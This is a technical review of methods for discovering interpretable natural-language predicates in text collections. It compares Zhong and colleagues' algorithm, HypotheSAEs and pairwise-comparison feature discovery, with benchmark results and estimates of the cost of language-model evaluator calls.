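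| Method | Clustering, F1 | Clustering, surface | Classification, F1 | Classification, surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Without relaxation | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Without refinement | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Plain prompting | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| One-hot embeddings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.57 | – | – |
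| K-means | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| Topic model | 0.43 | – | – | – |

Relaxation and refinement both help, with p-values below 0.001 in paired t-tests across the datasets, including a set of time series. The size of the gain from relaxation depends on the number of topics. On the news stories, which have only four topics, random suggestions and the full algorithm both scored 0.86. On the congressional bills, which have 21, the full algorithm scored 0.45 and random suggestions 0.31.

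This comparison slightly favors relaxation. Both versions test five candidates per step for fit, but the full algorithm first uses the evaluator to choose its five from a longer list. Random search with the same number of evaluator calls could test more candidates and might close part of the gap.

Predicates suggested by plain prompting can look about right and still sort the texts badly. On the congressional bills, plain prompting had a surface similarity of 0.47, not far below the full algorithm's 0.52, but its F1 was 0.16, compared with 0.45 for the full algorithm.

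On average, K-means did about as well as the full algorithm, although it produces no words, so describing the clusters in sentences barely lowered F1. K-means scored higher on DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia articles with 14 topics (0.75 against 0.68), and lower on the news stories (0.83 against 0.86). The method of Wang and colleagues, which handles only clustering, also scored 0.75 on DBPedia.

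Some of the predicates learned on DBPedia show what went wrong there.

| Reference topic | Share of texts | Learned topic | Share of texts | F1 | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artist | 7% | music | 12% | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| animal | 7% | a specific species of plant or animal | 14% | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| plant | 7% | a specific species of plant or animal | 14% | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| book | 8% | literary works | 7% | 0.64 | 0.5 |
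| company | 8% | business and industry | 7% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| film | 6% | film | 7% | 0.91 | 1 |
| athlete | 7% | sports | 7% | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Only "music" clearly fails. Judging by the figures, it covered about half of the articles on artists, and roughly 70% of the articles it covered were about something else. The plant and animal cluster contains nearly all the articles on both topics, but when two topics of equal size merge, neither can score above 0.67. Here Zhong and colleagues matched each reference with its best learned predicate, so the same predicate appears twice. The averages use one-to-one pairing, which would have matched one of the two topics with a worse predicate.

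The surface scores are less informative. "Music" for artists and "sports" for athletes both get 0.5, but their F1 scores are 0.37 and 0.98, respectively. Nearly every sports article in this dataset must be about an athlete, so the narrower word would fit the data little better. For "film", the algorithm found the exact reference, but the F1 was still only 0.91. The remaining errors presumably come from the evaluator, whose answers don't always agree with the dataset's labels.

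### Why the embedding matters

In the shop example, the vector could move towards messages about damaged items because their embeddings differed from those of the other messages. If the embedding model had put both kinds of message at the same point, the two terms of the sum would have cancelled, leaving no gradient to follow. The predicate "mentions a damaged item" would have improved the model just as much, and the evaluator could have judged it just as well, but the algorithm could have found it only by luck.

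Zhong and colleagues tested this dependence with one-hot embeddings, which give every text its own coordinate and so carry no information about which texts are similar. Average F1 for clustering fell from 0.64 to 0.50, lower than the 0.56 for the version with no vectors, perhaps because the algorithm was choosing candidates by their correlation with a meaningless score.

In classification, using one-hot embeddings hardly changed the result (0.72 against 0.73). The labels probably explain why classification differs from clustering here. With one-hot embeddings in the shop example, each message's score would depend only on the model's error for that message. The 28 refund requests that don't concern late deliveries would score high, and 16 of them mention damage. The 56 messages that don't ask for a refund would score low, and only 4 of them mention damage. A proposer could still notice that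 high-scoring messages mention damage more often. Clustering has no labels, so only the embeddings indicate which texts belong together.

On the four-topic news stories, one-hot embeddings scored 0.87 and neural ones 0.86, which contradicts Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that neural embeddings beat one-hot ones in every setting. A second neural embedding model gave averages of 0.60 for clustering and 0.73 for classification, so the results don't depend on one model.

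All the reference predicates concern topic, location or language, which text embeddings generally capture well. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well the method handles properties such as politeness or sarcasm. Instructing the proposer to focus on such a property would only partly help, because the embedding would still determine the order of the texts it is given.

### Results with newer models

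The benchmark used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the proposer, flan-t5-xl as the evaluator and Instructor-xl for the embeddings. All three are far behind the models of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the full benchmark with newer ones.

Zhong and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the proposer and GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator on mathematics problems from five labelled subareas. They told the proposer that they wanted clusters based on the skills each problem requires, and they report that the five learned predicates recovered all five subareas. They give no F1 for this run, and one match is loose because the predicate for precalculus is "involves calculus or limits".

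Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the algorithm a harder test in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, where it was a baseline for their own method. They used the same two GPT-4o models and a newer OpenAI embedding model, with ten refinement steps and three candidates per step. In their task, a text is labeled "yes" if it belongs to any of the most common fine-grained topics in a collection, and the algorithm has to recover those topics. The average F1 was 0.15 with five Wikipedia topics, including Atlantic hurricanes and episodes of *The Simpsons*. It was 0.16 with fifteen Wikipedia topics and 0.32 with five topics from congressional bills.

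The main problem was probably the label, which lumps unrelated topics together. All the vectors are fitted to the same errors, and a vague predicate that matches parts of several topics may reduce the loss more than an exact predicate for one topic. In the benchmark of Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, the 20 classes provide separate evidence about each attribute. The embeddings were not the main problem, since BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and has a language model name the clusters, scored 0.48, 0.40 and 0.65 on the same three tasks with the same embedding model.

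The comparison was somewhat uneven. Movva and colleagues adjusted their own method to each dataset and ran the older algorithm with three candidates instead of five. But they let the older algorithm learn from up to 20,000 texts, several times as many as in its original tests.

The recovered predicates predicted the label better than they named the topics behind it. On the task with fifteen topics, they mostly missed the topics, but the fitted model still had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that it scored a random "yes" text higher than a random "no" text 77% of the time. An analyst who looked only at prediction would not have known about the missed topics.

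Movva and colleagues also tested discretisation, using numerical features from their own method and a set of restaurant reviews. They used an F1 score to measure fidelity, or how closely a description matches its feature. Giving the proposer a sorted list with scores, as Zhong and colleagues do, lowered the F1 by 0.06 compared with giving it one list of high-scoring reviews and another of low-scoring ones.

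The quality of a description depends heavily on luck. When Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best description of a feature and 0.53 for the worst. A regression on the best descriptions explained 76% of the variation in the restaurants' ratings, and one on the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best description, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation on its own, while the worst, about the restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, explained almost none. Most of the benefit of generating several descriptions comes from the first few. Choosing the best of three instead of taking the first raised the F1 by 0.04, and going from three to five added only 0.01.

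## Other ways of finding predicates: sparse autoencoders and pairwise comparison

Zhong and colleagues' algorithm did badly when a label combined several topics. HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues compared with it, learns features from the texts alone and then tests which ones predict the label.

### How HypotheSAEs works

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a text's embedding using a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns the embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers in these experiments, into M activations and sets all but the k largest to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the embedding from the remaining activations, and training reduces the squared difference between the original embedding and the reconstruction. Because at most k features are active for any one text, each feature tends to specialise in something that recurs across texts. This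 stage uses no labels and no language model.

M and k control how specific the features are. On restaurant reviews, a network with 16 features might have one for any mention of price, while one with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. Movva and colleagues chose the sizes using validation data. They used 32 features with 4 active for a small Wikipedia task, and 4,096 features with 32 active for speeches from the US Congress.

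The next stage fits a regression that predicts the label from the activations. An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The method adjusts λ until the desired number of features, say 20, have nonzero weights.

Only these 20 need a description. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and suggests a predicate that separates them. It does this three times, GPT-4o-mini checks each suggestion on 200 texts, and the method keeps the one with the highest F1. In small datasets, the most strongly activating texts can be so similar that the description is too narrow. A feature for European leaders in general, for example, might get the description "articles about Napoleon". In those cases, Movva and colleagues drew texts from a wider range of activations, which required them to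 judge how specific a description should be.

Any statistical model can select the features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that holds chosen variables constant. For example, a political scientist could look for features that predict a speaker's party among speeches from the same chamber.

### What a good description guarantees

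HypotheSAEs selects a numerical feature and then replaces it with a sentence, so it matters how much predictive power the replacement can lose. Movva and colleagues measure predictive power by a separation score S. For an outcome between 0 and 1, S is the absolute difference between the average outcome where a yes-or-no feature is 1 and the average where it is 0. An autoencoder feature counts as 1 when its activation exceeds a threshold. They prove that

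S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) ÷ (the smaller of two shares: the texts where the description is 0, and the texts where the feature is 0).

If the feature is close to the outcome and the description is close to the feature, the description can't be far from the outcome. They call this a triangle inequality. A description can also predict better than its feature, by at most δ.

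Suppose a shop wants to know what predicts a refund request in 1,000 customer messages. One feature is active on 100 messages, and 80 of them ask for a refund. So do 270 of the other 900, so the feature's separation is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The description "mentions a damaged item" is also true of 100 messages, 90 of which activate the feature. Precision and recall are therefore both 0.9. The description and the feature are each 0 for 90% of the messages, so δ is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. The description's separation must be at least 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39.

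| Description | Feature | Messages | Refund requests, worst case | Refund requests if the mismatches are typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Active | 90 | 70 | 72 |
| True | Inactive | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| False | Active | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| False | Inactive | 890 | 270 | 267 |

In the worst case, the description misses ten messages that all ask for a refund and adds ten that don't. The share asking for a refund then falls from 80% to 70% among messages where the description is true and rises from 30% to 31.1% among the rest, so the separation equals the minimum of 0.39. If the mismatched messages are typical of their groups, the separation is 0.44.

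The guarantee is weak at the fidelity Movva and colleagues achieved. If precision and recall are both 0.79, the median F1 of their best restaurant descriptions, then δ is at least 0.21, but all but one of the method's significant predicates for news headlines had a separation of 0.16 or less. For effects that small, the inequality allows a description to have no separation at all. The inequality is a good reason to prefer faithful descriptions, but each description still has to be tested on new texts.

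### How well the hypotheses held up

Movva and colleagues ran this test on three real tasks: predicting which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a member of Congress belonged to. Each method produced 20 predicates per task, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each predicate was true of texts that the search had not used. The researchers then ran a regression on all 20 predicates and counted a weight as significant if p < 0.0025, a threshold that allows for 20 tests.

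The three baselines were the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, BERTopic with topics chosen by the same kind of penalised regression, and HypoGeniC. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples, and prompts it for new hypotheses when the current ones predict badly.

| Method | Headlines: significant | Headlines: AUC | Reviews: significant | Reviews: R² | Congress: significant | Congress: AUC |
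|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

HypotheSAEs found 45 significant predicates out of 60, and the best baseline, the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, found 24. On the reviews and speeches, HypotheSAEs learned from far more texts than the two baselines that rely on an evaluator, which could feasibly process only 20,000. But the gap in significant predicates was widest on the headlines, where all the methods used the full training set.

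The number of significant predicates overstates the number of separate findings. For restaurant reviews, four of the fifteen significant predicates concern staff behaviour. With 12,000 test speeches, even "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant, though its separation was only 0.01. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which probably reflects the procedural duties of the party then in the majority. HypoGeniC's higher R² on reviews has a similar weakness, since predicates such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" nearly restate the rating.

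A comparison with earlier research is more persuasive. Economists had already published a list of 300 phrases that distinguish the parties in these speeches. Counts of those phrases gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 predicates from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. The predicates were also easier to interpret. Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more, but the phrase doesn't show their opinion of the companies. The matching predicate, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", does.

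HypotheSAEs averaged an F1 of 0.57 on the three tasks with known topics, where the older algorithm had done badly. This is about 0.06 above BERTopic, the strongest baseline, but the lead varied from 0.10 on five Wikipedia topics to 0.02 on congressional bills. On the bills, BERTopic's wording was closer to the true topics, with a surface similarity of 0.88 against 0.78 for HypotheSAEs.

### When the sentence is only a label

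In the models of Zhong and colleagues, the sentence is the parameter, so rewording it changes the predictions. Many systems built on sparse autoencoders instead predict from the activations. The sentence is a label for a feature, usually written by a language model, and rewording it has no effect on the predictions.

A wrong label therefore does not reduce accuracy, so people may not notice it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe the most predictive feature for each of their datasets. One feature separated Italian entries from the rest with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", which would have misled a reader about what the classifier detected.

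Even a label that looks right can mislead when the data changes. Another feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. A capable evaluator given the same words as a predicate could have applied them in either language.

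Activations do have advantages over sentences. One pass through the network gives the values of every feature for a text, while an evaluator has to judge each sentence separately, which takes far more computation. Activations are also graded and don't depend on an evaluator's judgment, which can be wrong. Movva and colleagues measured how much their method lost by moving from activations to sentences. On restaurant reviews, R² fell by 0.06 when the evaluator's answers to 20 descriptions replaced the activations of the same 20 features. The descriptions, the evaluator or the restriction to 0 and 1 could each be responsible. On the congressional speeches, this step caused no loss. On headlines, most of the loss came before this step, since the full set of autoencoder features had an AUC 0.08 lower than the embeddings.

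HypotheSAEs uses activations to search for predicates, then uses the predicates' sentences to predict. Its reported results all come from evaluating the final sentences on held-out texts, so they test the words that a reader sees. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that once a concept has been found, a language model can annotate the data for it directly, without the activations. An analyst who skips this step and publishes the weights from the penalised regression next to the descriptions is reporting weights for the activations, which the descriptions only label.

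### Learning features from comparisons

HypotheSAEs can find only what is present in the embeddings, but other methods search without embeddings. Butler and colleagues evolve a set of written features over several generations. Arnaudo and colleagues have a language model compare items in pairs, and they then treat its reasons as data.

The language model, acting as a judge, compares two items, naming each relevant feature on which they differ and the item that has more of it. Because the wording varies from pair to pair, a second call groups these descriptions into a shared list of features. For every pair and feature, the method records +1 if the judge attributed more of the feature to the item shown first, −1 if it attributed more to the other, and 0 if it did not mention the feature.

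A statistical choice model turns these records into scores. Let Δ be the first item's true score on a feature minus the second item's. The model assumes that

P(the judge mentions the feature) = σ( log(2 cosh Δ) + γ ),

P(the judge favours the first item, if it mentions the feature) = σ( Δ + β ).

The term log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth version of the absolute value of Δ, so a large difference in either direction makes a mention more likely. Each feature has its own γ, which sets how readily the judge mentions it, and β is the judge's bias towards the item shown first.

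Take a feature with γ = −2 and a judge with β = 0.5. The judge mentions the feature 50% of the time if two items differ by 2 points and 21% of the time if they are equal, so not mentioning it is some evidence that the items are similar. When the judge does mention the feature, it picks the first of two equal items 62% of the time. If the items are 2 points apart, it picks the stronger one 92% of the time when that item comes first and 82% when it comes second. A simple count of wins would overrate items that came first more often. The choice model corrects for this by estimating β, the effect of position, from all the pairs together.

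The fit also gives each score a confidence interval, and the method drops features whose scores are mostly noise or cannot be determined from the comparisons. Arnaudo and colleagues prove that the likelihood has a local maximum near the true scores as the number of items grows. The proof assumes a single feature and a comparison of every pair, whereas their experiments use many features and compare a fraction of the pairs.

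The result is a score on a continuous scale, such as how much teamwork experience a cover letter shows, rather than a true-or-false predicate. This suits properties that vary by degree, which the rules for predicates exclude or reduce to yes or no. The name for a set of scores estimated from comparisons is chosen by grouping reasons, and it might not fit every reason in the group. A language model can score new items with less compute by rating each one directly on the named features, but the wording of those names then matters, as it does for a predicate.

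### What the comparisons recovered

The first test used 200 cover letters for a security engineering job at Google. A language model wrote them to specifications that varied in 18 properties, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. Sixteen of the properties were targets for recovery and two were controls. A property counted as recovered if the scores on some discovered feature correlated strongly enough with it.

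The pairwise method found 21 features and recovered all 16 targets, with matching names, at a cost of $3.45. When GPT-5.4 was given all 200 letters at once and asked for distinguishing features, it also listed 21 but recovered only 13 targets, at a cost of $0.26. The direct approach still recovered 13 when repeated scoring brought its cost to about that of the pairwise method, so it had never listed the missing properties. Having several copies of the model read random subsets of the letters recovered only 12.

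Most of this gain seems to come from asking about pairs rather than from the choice model. When a language model scored the letters once on all 32 features from the comparisons, it recovered 15 of the 16 targets, and all 16 with repeated scoring. The choice model's filter removed 11 of the 32 features without losing a target. The choice model's scores were also cleaner, with 16 of the 21 remaining features tracking exactly one property, compared with 14 when a language model scored them repeatedly.

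The letters were a favourable test because Arnaudo and colleagues made the properties nearly independent, whereas in real applications experience, education and prestige tend to go together. The planted differences may also be unusually explicit, because a language model wrote the letters to order.

The second test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to replies that change their mind. The task was to predict which of two replies to the same post earned the mark. From 300 exchanges, the method found 29 features of replies, including concrete illustrations and confrontational tone, and its filter kept 16. Arnaudo and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the scores and tested it on 800 held-out pairs.

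| Features | Number | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand in earlier research | 3,205 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |
| From comparisons, all | 29 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| From comparisons, filtered | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| Text embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0% |
| Suggested by GPT-5.4 without data | 16 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| Suggested by GPT-5.4 from a sample | 42 | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3% |
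| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sixteen readable features predict about as well as thousands of opaque ones, though the task is so hard that the number of words in the reply alone gives most of the same improvement over guessing. The intervals overlap throughout the table, but in a direct comparison at equal numbers of features, the filtered features were on average 3.6 points more accurate than those suggested from a sample, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.4.

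Features that GPT-5.4 suggested without seeing any exchanges were nearly as accurate, so accuracy provides little evidence that discovering features from data was necessary. But the discovered features were less redundant. By a standard measure, 16 of them varied like six to eight independent features, while 16 of GPT-5.4's varied like about four.

For the two rows from comparisons, a smaller language model rated every reply from 0 to 10 on each feature. The choice model served only to filter the features. When the scores came from new pairwise comparisons instead, accuracy was about 61.4% with all 29 features and 61.5% with the filtered 16.

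### Are sparse autoencoders good at discovery?

Movva and colleagues reported good results with sparse autoencoders, but around the same time other researchers found that simpler methods worked better. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations, either directly or after a sparse autoencoder had processed them. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with the autoencoder methods among the options and once without. Including those methods slightly lowered the average AUC when data was plentiful, and did not help when examples were few or one class was rare. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a given concept in text and for steering a model to include it in replies. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at both, and plain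 prompting was the best way to steer.

Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all involve acting on a concept that somebody has already specified. An autoencoder copies an activation imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the activation itself, and a classifier with labelled examples of the concept does better to use the activation. If nobody knows which concept matters, there are no examples to train on, but an autoencoder can still provide a list of candidates. Its errors also do less damage in discovery, where the analyst can test each candidate afterwards, than in detection or steering, where an unreliable feature directly spoils the result.

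The distinction fits the results, although Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and the same five people developed HypotheSAEs. They allow that autoencoders may become useful for known concepts too. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives some support for this. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, instead of using descriptions from a language model, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then performed almost as well as fine-tuning on the same benchmark, though prompting remained better. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from bad labels or badly chosen features.

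Other results cast doubt on how well sparse autoencoders discover features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tested how many of them four types of autoencoder could recover. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three types recovered 7–9%. The type that HypotheSAEs uses recovered the most, 43%, but like the others it found mainly the most common features. This is a serious limitation for an analyst looking for unknown concepts, since rare ones are presumably the easiest to overlook. The problem may be smaller for HypotheSAEs, because it learns at most a few thousand features from embeddings of 1,536 numbers, while the artificial activations had only 100 numbers each.

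Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. On real activations, these features were almost as easy to describe as those of ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. A feature's clear description is therefore poor evidence that training has found real structure in the data. Running HypotheSAEs with these constrained features would show how much its results depend on the training.

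*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) most directly challenges the use of sparse autoencoders, replacing the autoencoder with a search through stored examples. Its system gives a language model the average activation of a passage, but not the passage. The language model looks up similar activations in a database, reads the texts they came from and names a common theme. It then subtracts that theme from the activation and searches again. On passages from the same Wikipedia and congressional collections that Movva and colleagues used, the system's lists of themes covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as those of trained methods, including a sparse autoencoder.

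That autoencoder was a general-purpose one, pretrained on a wide range of text. The database also did badly on the bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents, and they made no similar change to the autoencoder. HypotheSAEs trains on the collection under study, so it doesn't depend on what a general corpus includes. It is also used for a different task, finding what predicts an outcome across thousands of texts, and Balasubramanian and Feizi did not test retrieval on that task.

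## What it costs to search over text

Searching for predicates costs money because the evaluator has to judge each candidate on many texts. The search may also return predicates that fit worse than untried ones, because nobody can take the derivative of a loss with respect to a sentence.

### Counting the calls

If each call asks about one predicate and one text, trying C candidates on N texts takes N × C calls. Fitting the weights adds none, because it reuses answers the evaluator has already given. In the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, the first pass turns K vectors into words, and each of R refinement rounds turns one more vector into words. If the evaluator checks c candidates per vector, then

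calls = N × c × (K + R).

When they clustered opening messages to ChatGPT, they used six clusters and five rounds, which makes 11 vectors. They tried around 100 predicates in total, or about nine per vector. On 1,024 messages this came to roughly 100,000 calls, and they kept the dataset small for that reason. (The main text of their paper gives 2,048 messages, which would double the count.)

The applications cost at most $50, so the providers' rate limits were a bigger obstacle than money. With a limit of 1,000 calls a minute, 100,000 calls take under two hours and 10 million take about a week.

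The benchmark cost less than $20 in fees, all for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the evaluator was a small, self-hosted open model. Running the benchmark, including the evaluator, took at most 200 hours on an A100 GPU. With ten datasets, five seeds and at least four methods, that averages no more than about an hour per run.

### The price of 10 million calls

Trying 100 predicates on 100,000 texts takes 10 million calls. Vendors charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose each call has 250 tokens for the text, 50 for the predicate and instructions, and 5 for the answer. The search then uses 3 billion input tokens and 50 million output tokens.

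In November 2026, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026). At those rates, the search costs $325. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, according to the price list in its *Flagship models*, which lowers the bill to $195. But each round needs the answers from the round before, so a first pass and five rounds could take two days.

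The table compares this with other models. The March 2026 prices for Gemini and for Claude Haiku, the evaluator that Butler and colleagues used, come from The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*.

| Evaluator | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 10 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $825 |
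| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $26,000 |

These costs are approximate, since models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. They also exclude any reasoning the evaluator does before answering. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each answer, its cost would rise by $1,000.

Any such cost figure soon goes out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of the previous small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The same search would have cost about $3,300 before the cut and $660 after. Prices can also rise. Google charges two and a half times as much for input to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as it did for the 2.5 version.

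### What each design has to evaluate

The number of calls depends heavily on what a method asks the language model to judge.

| Design | Calls during the search | With 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate on every text | texts × candidates | 10 million |
| Ten candidates per call | texts × candidates ÷ 10 | 1 million |
| Pairwise comparison, 16 per text | texts × 16 ÷ 2 | 800,000 |
| Descriptions of 20 pre-selected features | features × 3 descriptions × 200 texts | 12,000 |

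The search of Butler and colleagues takes 5,010 calls for 500 texts and ten generations, with ten features per call. Of these, 5,000 evaluate the lists of features and ten write them. Grouping the features reduces the cost by less than it reduces the number of calls, because each prompt has to contain all ten predicates. If a predicate takes 20 tokens, the GPT-6 Luna bill for 100 candidates falls from $325 to about $58, whereas a tenfold reduction would bring it to $32.50.

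Stopping early also saves money. A single list without refinement needs only 501 calls, and on the news stories the extra generations brought no improvement. On the other two tasks, most of the gain came from the first few lists that improved on their predecessors. Butler and colleagues recommend five to ten generations.

Pairwise comparison takes dn/2 calls for n items with d comparisons each, since every call covers two items. Comparing every pair would take 19,900 calls for 200 cover letters and about 5 billion for 100,000. One comparison can bring up any number of features, so the number of calls doesn't grow with the number of candidate features. But each call includes two texts and produces written reasons, so it costs more than a yes-or-no question. Arnaudo and colleagues spent $3.45 on the 200 letters in their test, and at the same rate 100,000 letters would cost about $1,700. They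 suggest discovering the features on a representative subset and then rating the remaining items directly, with one call each, but this loses the choice model's correction for the judge's biases.

HypotheSAEs uses the evaluator only to check three descriptions of each selected feature on 200 texts, so the number of calls does not depend on the size of the dataset. Movva and colleagues report that this takes 10 to 100 times less compute than recent methods based on language models. They give the following figures for the congressional speeches, at January 2025 prices.

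| Method | Speeches | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unchecked description per feature | 114,000 | 8 minutes | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 9.6 hours | $11.02 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 20,000 | 15 hours | $69.92 |

HypotheSAEs cost about a fiftieth as much as the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues and about a ninth as much as HypoGeniC, while using nearly six times as many speeches. The difference grows with the size of the dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that for 200,000 restaurant reviews, either of the two slower methods would cost over $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs.

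These figures cover only the search. A regression on the resulting predicates also needs the evaluator's answer for each predicate on every text. Testing 20 predicates on 12,000 held-out speeches takes 240,000 calls, 20 times as many as HypotheSAEs needed to find them. Zhong and colleagues' algorithm has a small advantage because it finishes with a full set of answers for the texts it searched.

### Ways to cut the bill

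The simplest way to make fewer calls is to search a sample. Trying 100 candidates on 2,000 texts takes 200,000 calls, and judging ten final predicates on the other 98,000 texts takes 980,000. The total is about 1.2 million calls instead of 10 million. But the sample may miss rare patterns. A predicate that is true of one text in 1,000 will be true of about two texts in the sample, with a 14% chance of being true of none.

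An analyst can also test every candidate on a few hundred texts and drop the worst before evaluating the rest on all the texts. This works when the candidates differ a lot. With 200 texts, the standard error of a percentage can be as high as 3.5 points, which is too large to tell two similar candidates apart.

If the program caches every answer, the evaluator only has to judge the new candidates in each refinement round. Caching doesn't reduce accuracy, but it works best when the evaluator judges predicates one at a time. Butler and colleagues keep their best features word for word from one generation to the next, but they put them in a new list each time and so have to judge them again.

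Vendors offer another kind of caching, for prompts that begin with the same text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page lists recently processed input at $0.02 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate, with a 25% surcharge on the normal rate the first time. If a program asks 100 questions about a 3,000-token speech and always puts the speech first, caching cuts the input cost to about an eighth. But a search returns to each speech only once per round, and by then the stored copy may have expired. OpenAI currently charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

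Zhong and colleagues suggest distillation, training a small, fast model to imitate the evaluator's answers. The small model would repeat the evaluator's mistakes and add its own. It would also have to judge sentences unlike any in its training data, because the search keeps producing new ones. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so most analysts would have to train an open model themselves. Doing so is hardly worth the trouble to save part of $325, but it could be worthwhile if the predicates are subtle enough to need an evaluator that costs $26,000.

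They also suggest asking a language model which candidates mean the same thing. Checking all 4,950 pairs among 100 candidates takes far fewer calls than evaluating one duplicate on 100,000 texts.

### What the search can miss

Even with unlimited calls, a search that changes one predicate at a time can get stuck. For example, a set of 100 news stories might be half about sports and half about politics, with 70% of each half in English and 30% in French. A clustering model with two predicates spreads each cluster's probability evenly over the texts that fit its predicate. It assigns each text to the smallest cluster it fits, or to a background cluster of all 100 if it fits neither predicate. Each text adds the logarithm of its cluster's size to the loss.

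| Predicates | Loss |
|---|---|
| "is in English", "is in French" | 399.4 |
| "is about sports", "is in French" | 400.1 |
| "is in English", "is about sports" | 413.4 |
| "is about sports", "is about politics" | 391.2 |

Suppose the algorithm starts with the two languages, and the proposer suggests only the two topics. Replacing either language with either topic makes the fit worse, so the algorithm keeps both languages. Replacing both at once would give the best fit in the table, but the algorithm replaces only one at a time, so it stays at a local optimum.

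The usual remedy is to restart from other random texts and keep the run with the lowest loss. Five starts take about five times as much computation as one, and the result still depends on luck. When Butler and colleagues ran their search with three seeds on a credit-risk task, cross-validated accuracy rose from 65–69% to 69–74%, but final accuracy still varied between seeds by about as much as the search had improved it.

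Zhong and colleagues found that the loss, averaged over their tasks, fell much faster per round with relaxation than with randomly chosen candidates. But the vectors can't show how close the result is to the best possible one. In integer programming, where the unknowns must be whole numbers, a relaxed problem also allows fractions, so its best solution sets a limit that no whole-number solution can beat. The vectors set no such limit, because a sentence can separate texts that the embeddings place together and so fit better than any vector.

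The search also depends on which features the proposer suggests, as GPT-5.4's omissions in the cover-letter test showed. On the Reddit debates, the features that GPT-5.4 suggested without seeing any data predicted well in small sets, but adding more of them soon stopped improving the predictions. Some suggestions are near-duplicates, which use up part of the budget and make the weights harder to interpret. Butler and colleagues show the proposer its recently rejected lists so that it won't suggest the same things again.

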